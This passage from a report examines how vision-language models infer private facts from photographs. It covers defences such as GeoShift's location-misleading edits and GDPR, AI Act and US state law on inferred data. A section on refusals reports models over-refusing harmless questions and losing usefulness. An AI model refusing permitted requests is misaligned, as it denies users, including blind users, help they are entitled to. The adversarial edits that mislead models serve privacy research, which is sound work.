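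Other recent work tries to make such changes less disruptive. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) proposes changes that affect a model's answers to some questions but not others, so that the picture remains useful. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) combines the changes with hidden data so that the original picture can be restored exactly. Both ideas could make people more willing to protect their pictures, but a less disruptive change may still fail on an unfamiliar model.

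### Moving a photograph to a false location

Shi and colleagues developed a different approach, called GeoShift. It changes what the picture shows so that the visible evidence points to the wrong place:

1. A VLM lists the features that should stay the same, such as climate, terrain, plants and how built-up the area is. It then chooses a false location that shares them.
2. The model lists the details that reveal the true location and plans a few edits that suggest the false one. It can also plan a faint watermark that names the false location.
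3. An image editor changes only the selected parts of the picture.

In a photograph of a sailing ship in San Diego, for example, GeoShift changed the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaced "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and "California" with "Australia" in the visible text, and turned the American flag into an Australian one. A model placed the edited photograph, which also had a faint Sydney watermark, in Sydney.

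The researchers tested GeoShift on their 525 outdoor photographs. The table shows the share of these photographs that each model placed within each distance of the true location, with Gemini 3 Flash planning the edits.

| Distance | GPT-5 mini, original | GPT-5 mini, edited | Gemini 3 Flash, original | Gemini 3 Flash, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 17.0% | 2.5% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| 25 km | 48.4% | 9.1% | 58.5% | 12.0% |
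| 2,500 km | 87.1% | 58.9% | 94.9% | 64.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash's median location error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km on the edited pictures. The models still placed most of these pictures in roughly the right part of the world, but that is of little use to a stalker.

Planning the edits together made a large difference. With the watermark alone, GPT-5 mini still placed 15.6% of the pictures within 1 km. It placed 9.5% within that distance when the researchers simply asked an image generator to make each picture look like the false location, but this changed the pictures much more visibly. Compressing or resizing the edited pictures, as many websites do, barely weakened the protection.

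GeoShift took about 36 seconds and cost about 6 cents per picture. The researchers tried planning the edits with an open model on their own computer, which halved the cost but took longer, changed the pictures more noticeably and protected them less well. Gemini 3 Flash placed 9.3% of the pictures edited this way within 1 km of their true location. Both versions sent the picture to Google's image editor, so a user would have to show Google the unprotected photograph to hide its location from everyone else. Shi and colleagues suggest doing everything on the user's own device in future.

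#### How it fails

Shi and colleagues also tested attackers who know how GeoShift works. Attackers did best when they asked a model for three possible locations instead of one. At least one of GPT-5 mini's three guesses was within 25 km of the true location for 27.1% of the pictures, although an attacker would still have to find out which guess was right. Asking the models to ignore clues that conflicted with the rest of the picture helped less.

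The researchers examined the edited pictures that a model could still locate. In 35% of these failures, the scene contained something too distinctive for small edits to disguise. In the other 65%, the model detected contradictions among the clues and rejected the false ones. This second type of failure will probably become more common, since both models tested were inexpensive and a stronger one may detect more contradictions.

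Shi and colleagues argue that protecting a picture is easier than locating it, because the defender needs only one plausible false location while the attacker has to find the true one. This advantage is real for a single picture but smaller for an album, because pictures of the same street that appear to come from several cities would reveal the editing. They propose editing all pictures taken in one place to suggest the same false location, but they have not tested this.

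The edits also make the picture untrue. That may not matter for a photograph of an evening walk, but an edited photograph of a protest or a flooded street is no longer reliable evidence of what happened there. Friends who know the harbour in San Diego may also notice that the Australian flag doesn't belong there.

### Warnings before posting

A privacy adviser is a program that warns people about a picture before they share it and leaves the decision to them. Orekondy and colleagues designed one that applies their risk score to every photograph, using each user's own ratings. A program that scores pictures on the CPRT scale could give similar warnings, but without adjusting them to each user.

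On VISPR's test photographs, the scores from both of Orekondy and colleagues' models were off by about 0.65 points on average. The researchers calculated the correct scores from the annotators' labels, so a model can do well on this test and still miss anything that isn't on the list of attributes. If none of the attributes applies, the correct score is fixed at 0.5, which is below the lowest rating a user can give. The dormitory photograph would probably fall into this group, so the student would get no warning about the banner.

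Warnings based on people's preferences can miss the same risks that people miss. Akcay and colleagues suggest prioritizing warnings about the objects that most influence people's judgments, such as medicine. This would avoid bothering users with minor details, but it would mostly tell them about things they already notice. Participants in that study hardly reacted to landmarks, which a useful warning might point out.

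A program could instead ask a VLM what it can infer from the picture and show the user the answer. The student would learn more from "This picture suggests that you live in Wisconsin" than from a risk score of 3. Shi and colleagues suggest a similar tool for location, which would flag risky pictures without editing them.

Neither the VISPR tests nor the study of background objects shows whether warnings change what people post. People may start to ignore an adviser that warns too often. The warnings also go to the person posting the picture, whose preferences may differ from those of the other people in it.

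### When the model refuses

Developers can train a model to refuse questions about private attributes. Unlike the other defences, this can protect people who don't know that a photograph of them exists. Refusal rates vary widely. When Xing and colleagues asked three open models direct questions about people's age, race and similar attributes in 400 pictures, LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0% and InternVL3 53.7%. Newer commercial models have refused more often on other tests. In Pei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer for most of the VISPR photographs.

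A model that refuses to answer a direct question about someone in a picture may still reveal the answer when it describes the picture. Xing and colleagues found that, in all three open models, the internal direction for refusing was nearly unrelated to the one for leaving out personal details. Training a model to refuse may therefore do little to stop it from mentioning someone's race in a caption, and developers would need to test refusals and descriptions separately.

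Refusing too often also makes a model less useful. Pei and colleagues asked the models which private attributes a photograph discloses, which a privacy adviser needs to know. A model that refuses to answer for most photographs can't warn people about what their photographs reveal. A model may also refuse to tell a blind person whether an envelope on the table is addressed to them.

Xing and colleagues' comparison with another protection method, ImageProtector, gives some idea of how much refusals can reduce a model's usefulness. ImageProtector alters pictures so that models refuse to answer questions about them. With the altered pictures, Qwen2.5-VL refused 96.6% of the direct questions about personal attributes, but its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 63.1% to 31.4%. These refusals came from altered pictures rather than a developer's training, so the exact figures don't apply to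 models trained to refuse. But they show why a model should be called protective only if it also answers harmless questions, however high its refusal rate.

Whether a question is harmless can depend on the situation. Yang and colleagues' guidelines, for example, would let a model locate a tourist landmark but not a political protest, and the leading models they tested often failed to make such distinctions. Refusals have also proved unreliable in general, and people can run open models that don't refuse.

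### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Who must act | What is lost from the picture | Whether protection lasts as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding pictures of certain rooms or screens | The camera's owner, in advance | The whole picture | Yes, if nobody shares the picture |
| Blurring or covering | The person who posts | The hidden details | Partly, because models may infer more from what remains |
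| Small pixel changes | The person who posts | Little that people can see, but some usefulness to models | Probably not, since the changes often work poorly on other models |
| Content edits | The person who posts | The accuracy of some details | Partly, because better models may notice contradictions |
| Warnings | The person who posts, by heeding them | Nothing, unless that person then edits or withholds the picture | Only if the adviser improves too, and not for pictures already online |
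| Refusals | The model's developer | Nothing | Only against people who use a model that refuses |

Protection has to work for as long as copies of a photograph exist. Anyone can save a copy today and give it to a better model in five years, and the person who posted it can't add new protection to that copy. A solid black box over a name will still hide the name, because the pixels underneath are gone. A light blur is less safe because it preserves some of the original information. Changing pixels to mislead a model is riskier still, because the details remain in the picture and the protection depends on how particular models process it.

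The first five defences also depend on whoever took or posted the picture. If one student posts a photograph of a shared dormitory room, the roommate whose banner is on the wall can't blur it, edit it or respond to a warning. The roommate can ask for the picture to be taken down, but first has to find out that it is online.

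## What does the law say about inferences from images?

In the European Union, the main rules on inferences from images are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and a ban in the AI Act that has applied since February 2025. In the United States, the most relevant rules are state laws. Several of these EU and state laws are strictest about biometric data, which come from measuring a person's body or behaviour. Clothes and rooms mostly fall outside the biometric rules, but other parts of the GDPR protect many of the facts someone could infer from them.

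### When a photograph is personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, adds that a person is identifiable if the organisation that holds the data, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them or single them out.

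A recognisable face usually makes a photograph personal data. The dormitory photograph shows nobody, but the student posted it under a username, and Article 4 lists online identifiers among the ways to identify a person. It is less clear whether a picture of an empty kitchen with no account attached is personal data. Programs like Raven, which can match a room to an address, strengthen the case that it is, because they make it easier to find out who lives there.

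A conclusion about a person is also personal data. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the term includes opinions and assessments. A company that records "Wisconsin" next to the student's username therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the student's interests. It must normally tell the student about the record and provide a copy on request.

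The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who privately asks a chatbot where a friend took a holiday picture is probably exempt, and someone who asks about a stranger's picture and tells nobody the answer might be too. Other laws, such as those against stalking, may still apply. Police forces follow a separate EU directive, which allows them to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary.

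### Facts that a photograph reveals indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, lists the kinds of data that EU law protects most strictly: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

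Many of the attributes that researchers test are not on the list in Article 9 of the GDPR. Tömekçe and colleagues inferred eight attributes from Reddit pictures, including income, occupation and place of residence, and none of the eight is on the list. A company that infers someone's home address from a photograph must follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, but Article 9 applies only if the address also reveals something on the list.

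Under recital 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, processing photographs "should not systematically be considered" processing of special categories of data, because a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with specific technical means that allow unique identification. Storing a portrait is therefore not biometric processing in itself, but turning it into a template for face recognition is. This reasoning concerns biometric data, so it doesn't settle whether a photograph can reveal someone's religion or health.

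The leading case on indirect disclosure is *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2022. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce both people's sexual orientation.

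The wording of Article 9 left doubt about whether it protects all inferred information equally. It prohibits processing data "revealing" political opinions or religion, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that "revealing" fits information that someone deduces, whereas "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. On that reading, inferred religion would receive stronger protection than inferred sexual orientation.

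The judges rejected the distinction. They pointed out that the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal", and that a narrow reading would undermine the regulation's aim of a high level of protection. They concluded that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. They described such disclosure as an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", which is very close to what this report calls attribute inference.

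A partner's name is much stronger evidence than most cues in photographs, so the Lithuanian case doesn't show how strong a cue must be. The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about people who ordered pharmacy-only medicines online. *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) explains that the orders were health data even though it was only probable that the medicines were for the customers themselves. A photograph of a pill bottle on someone's shelf raises the same doubt about whose medicine it is. The Court set no minimum probability, so it is unclear how many other explanations a cue can have before Article 9 stops applying.

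#### Whether the purpose matters

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a more limited view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Under the guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair or wearing glasses is not special category data in itself, but Article 9 applies if someone processes the footage to deduce such data. This approach lets a shop film its entrance without having to treat all footage of wheelchair users as health data.

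The Court has since made purpose less important. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* reports that, in a 2023 case about Meta's use of browsing data, the Court held that data can qualify as sensitive even if the company isn't seeking sensitive information. The German law firm HÄRTING, in *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, calls the Court's interpretation of Article 9 "extremely broad". Taken literally, that interpretation could cover a street photograph with a wheelchair user in the background. None of these cases concerned such a photograph, so the guidelines' examples may still hold.

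An exception in Article 9 allows organisations to process data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A woman who posts a selfie in a headscarf has made the scarf public, but it is less clear that she has made her religion public. In the Meta case, the Court required a clear, deliberate choice to make the data available to everyone, which a bystander in somebody else's picture has not made.

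### Whether a wrong inference counts

A false conclusion about someone's religion or sex life can still be special category data. The Court held in the Meta case that the accuracy of the information does not matter, and it applied the same principle to photographs in *Russmedia*.

The case began in 2018, when an unidentified person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, stating that a woman was offering sexual services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Data protection* (2025), the advertisement included her phone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. She told Russmedia, the marketplace's owner, that the advertisement was untrue. Russmedia removed it within an hour, but other websites had already copied it.

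Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the photographs do not seem to have been intimate. The sensitive part was the accompanying claim, which the Court treated as data about the woman's sex life whether or not it was true. The same should apply when a model produces such a claim. If a program wrongly records that a man in a photograph is gay, the record is still special category data.

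This helps people who could otherwise correct a mistake only by disclosing the truth. The man can ask the company to delete the record on the ground that it had no right to create it, without revealing his actual orientation. He can do this only if he finds out that the record exists.

The ruling also requires marketplaces to look for advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser is the person the data describes or has that person's explicit consent. Woods argues that parts of the reasoning could apply to other platforms, and notes that a platform might have to scan everything to find the sensitive posts. If the duty extended to pictures that reveal religion or health indirectly, platforms might have to make the same inferences that the law protects people from.

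### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission came close to proposing that Article 9 no longer protect inferred data. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited enhanced protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. PYMNTS reported that the draft expressly excluded information derived through comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. This wording closely follows that of C-184/20, so the change would have reversed the ruling. A photograph of someone at a party rally might have lost its special status, although a photograph of a party membership card would probably have kept it.

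The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025), *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. Some criticism still in circulation applies to the leaked draft of the Omnibus, not the published proposal.

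Two other parts of the proposal could affect photographs. One would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. A company with a picture of an unnamed person's kitchen could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to it, even if Raven's users could find the address. EU member governments rejected this change on 21 October, when the Council of the EU agreed its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

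The other would create an exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI. According to a note from the Council of the EU, it would apply only if an organisation does not aim to process special category data but some remain anyway, and only with safeguards. For example, a developer might collect millions of street photographs to train a model to recognise vehicles, and some would show people outside mosques or clinics. The exception could cover those pictures, but not a system built to infer religion, because its developer would be aiming to process special category data.

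The Council tried to limit this exception during its negotiations. A draft described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* would exclude from it data collected through prompts when a company develops AI. This would presumably stop companies from using the exception to train AI on pictures that users upload with their questions.

None of this is law yet. The institutions can start negotiating once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *Ranking*, the campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, so the text could still change considerably. For now, inferred data keep the protection the Court has given them.

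### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that categorise individual people based on their biometric data to infer any of the following:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- sex life or sexual orientation

Companies may not sell or use such systems in the EU, and those that do can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not cover inferences about health, age, sex or income. The Act can class systems that infer other protected traits from biometric data as high-risk, and it will require measures such as risk management and human oversight for those systems.

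The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Sorting images by hair colour, for example, remains legal. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users under the Act.

Whether the ban applies to a photograph depends mainly on what counts as biometric data. Article 3(34) of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images, that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition is similar but also requires that the data allow or confirm unique identification. If a program sorts faces into groups but cannot recognise anyone, the data it uses can therefore count as biometric under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

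In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, the European Commission excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, from the ban. Its examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce people's religion from their faces or tattoos. Since the claim is enough, a company can't escape the ban by showing that its product doesn't work. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

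Software that analyses both clothing and the body is harder to classify. Veritone Track, for instance, searches by build and hair as well as by jackets and shoes. Build and hair are physical characteristics, so a similar system could process biometric data even if it never analyses a face. It would still fall outside this ban if it only matched pictures and inferred none of the listed traits.

### A face, a headscarf and a mosque

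Suppose a company runs software on photographs of named people to infer which of them are Muslim, and records the results. The company doesn't have their consent, and no other exception applies. The software could base its inferences on the shape of people's faces, the headscarves some of them wear, or the inside of a mosque shown in some pictures.

| What the software uses | AI Act ban | GDPR Article 9 | How strong the evidence is |
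|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Applies | Covers the recorded religion | Very weak, since a face may suggest ancestry but not belief |
| Headscarf | Does not apply, according to the guidelines | Covers the recorded religion | Often fairly good, but people also cover their heads for other reasons |
| Inside of a mosque | Does not apply, because a building is not biometric data | Covers the recorded religion | Good if the person is praying, much weaker if they are looking around |

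The AI Act is strictest about inferring beliefs from people's bodies, which are the weakest evidence of what they believe. The ban makes some sense if the aim is to stop companies from selling systems that claim to make such inferences. Some people can also take off a scarf or avoid a building, but they can't change their face as easily. But a government that wanted a list of Muslims would get a more accurate one from scarves and mosques, and this ban would not stop it.

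The GDPR treats all three methods alike once the company has recorded a person's religion, but differently while it has only the photographs. An ordinary portrait is not special category data under recital 51. Under the Court's reasoning, a headscarf or a picture of someone praying may indirectly reveal a religion. Under the European Data Protection Board's video guidelines, filming a church does not automatically fall under Article 9, but the camera's operator must take particular care when weighing its interests against those of the people it films.

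A vision-language model makes these distinctions harder to apply, because it processes the face, the scarf and the building together. If it answers "probably Muslim", the company may say the model relied on the scarf, which the ban allows. The model's explanation is poor evidence of this, but a regulator could test the claim by editing only the faces and seeing whether the answers change.

### State laws in the United States

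Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their biometric identifiers, which it defines as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The definition expressly excludes photographs, demographic data, descriptions of tattoos, and physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour.

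Federal judges have read the exclusion for photographs narrowly. They have allowed claims to proceed where a company scanned faces in photographs, reasoning that the scan is separate from the picture. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle Illinois claims over the face groups in Google Photos. A company that recorded only "tall, brown hair, red coat" would probably be outside the Act, since a coat is not on the list of identifiers and the Act excludes physical descriptions such as height and hair color.

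A scan of a face may also fall outside the Act if it can't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because the company had processed his face in pictures that friends uploaded. A federal appeals court ruled against him because a biometric identifier must be capable of identifying a person, and the numbers Facebook had computed from his face could not identify him. By the same logic, a program that infers people's religion from their faces could fall outside the Illinois law if it can't recognise them, although the EU bans such programs.

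The Illinois Act lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which gives companies a strong reason to comply. But it does not apply to state and local government agencies, or to their contractors when working for them. The Act would therefore do little to restrict a police department's use of clothing searches, even if it covered clothing.

#### Inferences as personal information

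The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other information to create a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them itself or drew them from public sources. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm if that is a trade secret.

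If the student lived in California, they could use this law to ask a business that had profiled them whether it had recorded "Wisconsin", provided the business was large enough for the law to apply. Getting the inference deleted could be harder, because the right to deletion covers information the business collected from the consumer. Californians can also limit how businesses use sensitive information, such as data revealing religion, but not if the business collects or processes it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about people.

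California regulations that took effect in January 2026 come closest to addressing inferences from scenes. Businesses must assess the risks before using automated processing to infer facts such as someone's health or economic situation from their presence in a sensitive location. These locations include clinics, places of worship and domestic violence shelters. Because the rule depends on where the person was, it could apply to a business that learned this from a photograph, but it does not ban the inference.

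Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in 2024, protects health information more broadly. It covers health information that a company infers from non-health data, including by machine learning, and generally requires consent for uses that aren't necessary to provide a service the person requested. The act could apply to a company that inferred a pregnancy from pictures of someone's clothes.

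Neither state's law governs police searches, which must comply with the US Constitution. The Constitution's protection does not depend on biometrics. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against an aerial surveillance programme in Baltimore that showed people only as dots. The judges found that following the dots over many days let police deduce who people were and how they lived, so the police needed a warrant. The decision gives some support to the American Civil Liberties Union's concern about following one person through weeks of footage, but it is less relevant to searching a single evening's recordings for a red coat.

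### Whether clothing and scenes need stricter rules

Critics argue that laws built around biometrics protect people from only one way of learning sensitive facts about them. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), argues that "modern discrimination happens through inference". The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gives the example of a courier company that tracks an employee's work phone, notices regular lunchtime visits to a clinic and infers an illness. Someone could draw the same conclusion from a series of photographs of the employee outside the clinic, without measuring the employee's body.

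In the EU, this argument shows a gap in the AI Act but not in the law as a whole. Article 9 of the GDPR covers the employer's conclusion about the illness, whether it came from a phone, a face or a photograph of a waiting room. The gap is wider in the United States, where protection depends on the state, the type of data and whether the user is a business or the police. Even in the EU, the AI Act can stop a company from selling a face-based system, whereas the GDPR mostly regulates whoever processes the data, and the person affected may never learn of the inference and so never complain.

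Opponents of broader rules worry that such rules would cover almost everything. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that it is already hard to decide what "reveals" sensitive data, because AI can make any detail relevant. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything". This objection is strong for photographs. If every picture from which someone could deduce a religion needed explicit consent, a newspaper archive or a tourist's public album could become hard to keep, although journalism has its own exemptions. A ban on recognising religious dress could also stop a model from telling a blind user that the person at the door is a nun.

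The objection is much weaker against a rule that restricts how people use the conclusion. A law could let a model describe a headscarf when a user asks, but forbid a company to use the scarf to add a religion to someone's profile. Californians' right to limit the use of sensitive information already depends partly on whether a business aims to infer characteristics about them. But companies can deny having that aim, and a searchable archive of detailed descriptions can serve as a list of believers even if nobody built it for that purpose. A workable rule would therefore also need to limit how long companies keep the descriptions and whether anyone can search them by person.
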